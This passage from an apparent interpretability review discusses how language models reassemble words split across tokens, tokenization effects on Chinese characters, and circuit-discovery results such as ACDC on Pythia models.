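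Other pairs shared a first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". For these pairs, the same attention patch closed 1% of the gap, but patching the second layer's MLP closed 53%. The attention block therefore brings in information about the first fragment, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Attention and MLPs had the same roles in all twelve models tested. The process took one to five layers in models that encode relative positions by rotating queries and keys, and five to ten in models that add a learned vector for each position.

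Busigin and Pinter's similarity measure also predicted the model's behavior. For the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, the model predicted the same next token as it did for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. Some splits led to badly wrong predictions. After "advance" and "d", the model suggested "raft", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft", whereas after "ad" and "vanced" it continued with words such as "technology".

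The depth at which Llama 2 7B seems to assemble a word depends on the method.

| Method | What it detects | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Patching hidden states | Enough information to restore most of the word's later state | 2 |
| Patchscopes | A state from which the model can write the word | 5–7 |
| Closest input embedding | A state that resembles the word's input vector | 8 onwards, best at 15 |

The first and last rows concern artificially split words, while the middle row concerns words that always have several tokens. The large difference between the first and last rows suggests that a hidden state can contain information about a word well before it resembles the word's input embedding. A researcher using only the last method could conclude that the model assembles the word in its middle layers, even though most of the necessary information has reached the last fragment by layer 2.

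Busigin and Pinter's method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison. They leave open whether the same mechanism handles rare words and names that have no single-token version, but Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that the model assembles many of those too.

### Chinese characters that share a token

If models always assembled words completely, the fragments should not affect how models represent a word's meaning. Chinese characters provide a test. Many contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at their meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎), for example, both contain the grass radical. UTF-8 usually encodes a Chinese character as three bytes, and characters with the same radical often begin with the same bytes because the encoding orders them by radical. Tokenizers build tokens from bytes, so these characters often begin with the same token too.

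*Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B compare pairs of Chinese characters in which a shared radical did not always coincide with a shared token. The table shows one set for Llama 3, containing 骆 ("camel") and four other characters.

| Second character | Same radical | Same first token |
|---|---|---|
| 骁 (good horse) | Yes | Yes |
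| 骷 (skeleton) | No | Yes |
| 驮 (an animal's load) | Yes | No |
| 矗 (upright) | No | No |

The models had to decide whether two characters have the same radical, rate how similar their meanings are, and pick the odd one out of five. According to Haslett, mismatches between tokens and radicals systematically distorted the answers in all three tasks. Similarly, in 12 European languages, the models grouped words partly by whether they ended in the same token, not only by whether they had the same suffix. In *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, Haslett, Chan and Hsiao also found that in 17 languages, GPT-4o and Llama 3 overestimate the similarity of words that share tokens.

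The models judged characters with a single token less accurately than characters split into three tokens. Common characters are more likely to have their own token, so familiarity alone would have made the models more accurate on single-token characters. One explanation is that a single token hides the bytes that indicate the radical.

These experiments measured only the models' answers, so they don't show where in the model the tokens affect those answers. The representation of the assembled character may retain information about its first token, or later layers may attend to that token's position when they make the comparison. Either way, how a word is split can still affect a model that is able to recover the word from its fragments.

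### Circuits found with single-token names

Many circuit studies avoid split words by using only prompts whose key words are single tokens. This keeps the prompts the same length, so researchers can patch between matching positions, and lets them compare two answers with a single logit difference. But it also excludes words that the model has to assemble from several tokens.

In the indirect object identification task, a model should complete "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, using names that are each a single token. Attention heads called name movers attend from the last position to the correct name and copy it to the output.

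Suppose we replace Anna with Annika, and the tokenizer splits the name into "Ann" and "ika". The model first has to produce "Ann", but its early layers may have assembled the full name at "ika". A name mover could attend to "Ann" and copy it, or attend to "ika" and convert the name back into its first token. At the next step, the model can produce "ika" by copying the token that followed "Ann" earlier in the sentence, without having to identify who received the ball. A circuit for single-token names may therefore perform only part of the computation for longer names, or work differently on them.

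*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several follow-ups to the original study. One found that the circuit can fail on ordinary examples of the task. Another found similar circuits in Pythia models of different sizes, and a third found that different sentence templates produce different families of circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. As the paper describes them, these studies vary the examples, model or template rather than the number of tokens in a name.

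Research on factual recall includes multi-token subjects, because only the answer has to be a single token. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier patching experiments in which information about "The Space Needle" was concentrated at its last token, "le". This makes sense because at "Space" the text could still be about the Space Needle, a space station or the film *Space Jam*. Patching only the first token of such a subject could miss most of the information. The result supports the same general account of assembly, but it doesn't show how name movers output a name that spans several tokens.

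### Different circuits for rare and common words

Makou and colleagues kept the number of tokens fixed and varied how common the words were. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model had to repeat the target. The researchers divided the words into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training data and made a fifth set that combined all four. Every word was lowercase and a single token, and word lengths matched across the bands.

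They found the circuits with ACDC, an automatic method that tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces the signal along a connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt and removes the connection if the model's output stays close enough to the original. Running ACDC three times for each set of words on each model produced 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialized. In the four larger models, rare words produced larger circuits than common ones. Overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either. In every model, it was slightly higher within a frequency band than between bands.

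To test whether the differences mattered, they started with the connections common to all five sets, added those found for only one set, and measured how much accuracy rose on that set and on the others.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, same set | Accuracy gain, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
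| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.366 share only about 54% of their connections. But connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Repeated searches on the same band also found different connections. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches, yet the resulting circuits performed equally well on each other's test prompts.

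The similar performance suggests that ACDC picks one of many sufficient sets of connections. If a signal can reach the output by two routes, ACDC can remove either one, and small differences between prompts may determine which it keeps. In another test, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the last position with the one from a prompt in a different frequency band. The four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

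In the largest model, circuits from rarer words had 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, while circuits from common words had only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. Their tests could miss very small advantages, and they didn't examine whether different token positions or features within a component were specialized.

The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, even those that the search removed. Evaluating the connections common to all five sets this way raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only those connections. An incomplete circuit can therefore appear to explain nearly the whole behavior.

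To check their method, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the circuit tests detected the difference. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement in Pythia gave the same result as the copying task, with different connections that worked across bands.

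Low overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that a model computes something in two ways. High overlap can also wrongly suggest that the computation is the same, because the same attention head can carry different information in different prompts. Makou and colleagues cite evidence of this for name-mover heads. To compare how a model processes a word under two splits, researchers would need to count shared components, swap hidden states between the splits, and test each circuit on both.

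### Replacing the tokenizer

Bhardia and colleagues compared the circuits that several models use to judge whether one four-digit number is greater than another. In the Qwen models, a few attention heads in the middle or later layers produced the signal for the answer. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal appeared earlier and was spread over more components. The tokenizer can't be the only reason, because Gemma 2 has single-digit tokens just as Qwen does. The models differ in training and design as well as in their tokenizers.

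A cleaner test would keep a model's trained layers and give it a new vocabulary, with new embeddings and a new unembedding. In an extreme case, the vocabulary would be the 256 possible bytes, and "strawberry" would take ten tokens. Zheng and colleagues' single-character splits divide plain English text into the same units, but their models had no training on such input, so any failure could reflect unfamiliarity. Methods that make an ordinary model produce text one byte at a time don't provide this test either, because they recombine the probabilities of its existing tokens and leave its weights unchanged.

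Kaplan and colleagues had Llama 2 represent the same text with fewer tokens. They took the hidden states the model had built for multi-token words and added them to its vocabulary as new single tokens, without updating the other weights. The model could read and produce the new tokens, and its language modeling performance stayed about the same. Its later layers can evidently work with a word that arrives as one vector. But the experiment only measured performance, so it doesn't show whether the model used the same circuits for the new tokens as for the original ones.

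The tests that come closest to directly showing how tokenization affects representations and circuits use small models. Chawla's group scrambled the tokens for Othello squares and found that the board representation survived. In Baeumel's addition experiment, the digits that probes could decode changed with the output tokens. Neither group replaced the tokenizer of a trained language model.

None of the studies discussed here takes a known circuit in a language model, replaces the model's tokenizer or converts the model to bytes, and then looks for the circuit again. If most word assembly happens in the early layers, the greatest changes should appear there and in the last layers, which have to turn words back into tokens. For indirect object identification, researchers could retrain only the embeddings, the unembedding and the first few layers on bytes, then test whether the original name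 mover heads still identify the recipient. If they do but the model misspells the name, the circuit for choosing the recipient has survived and the error comes from producing the name byte by byte.
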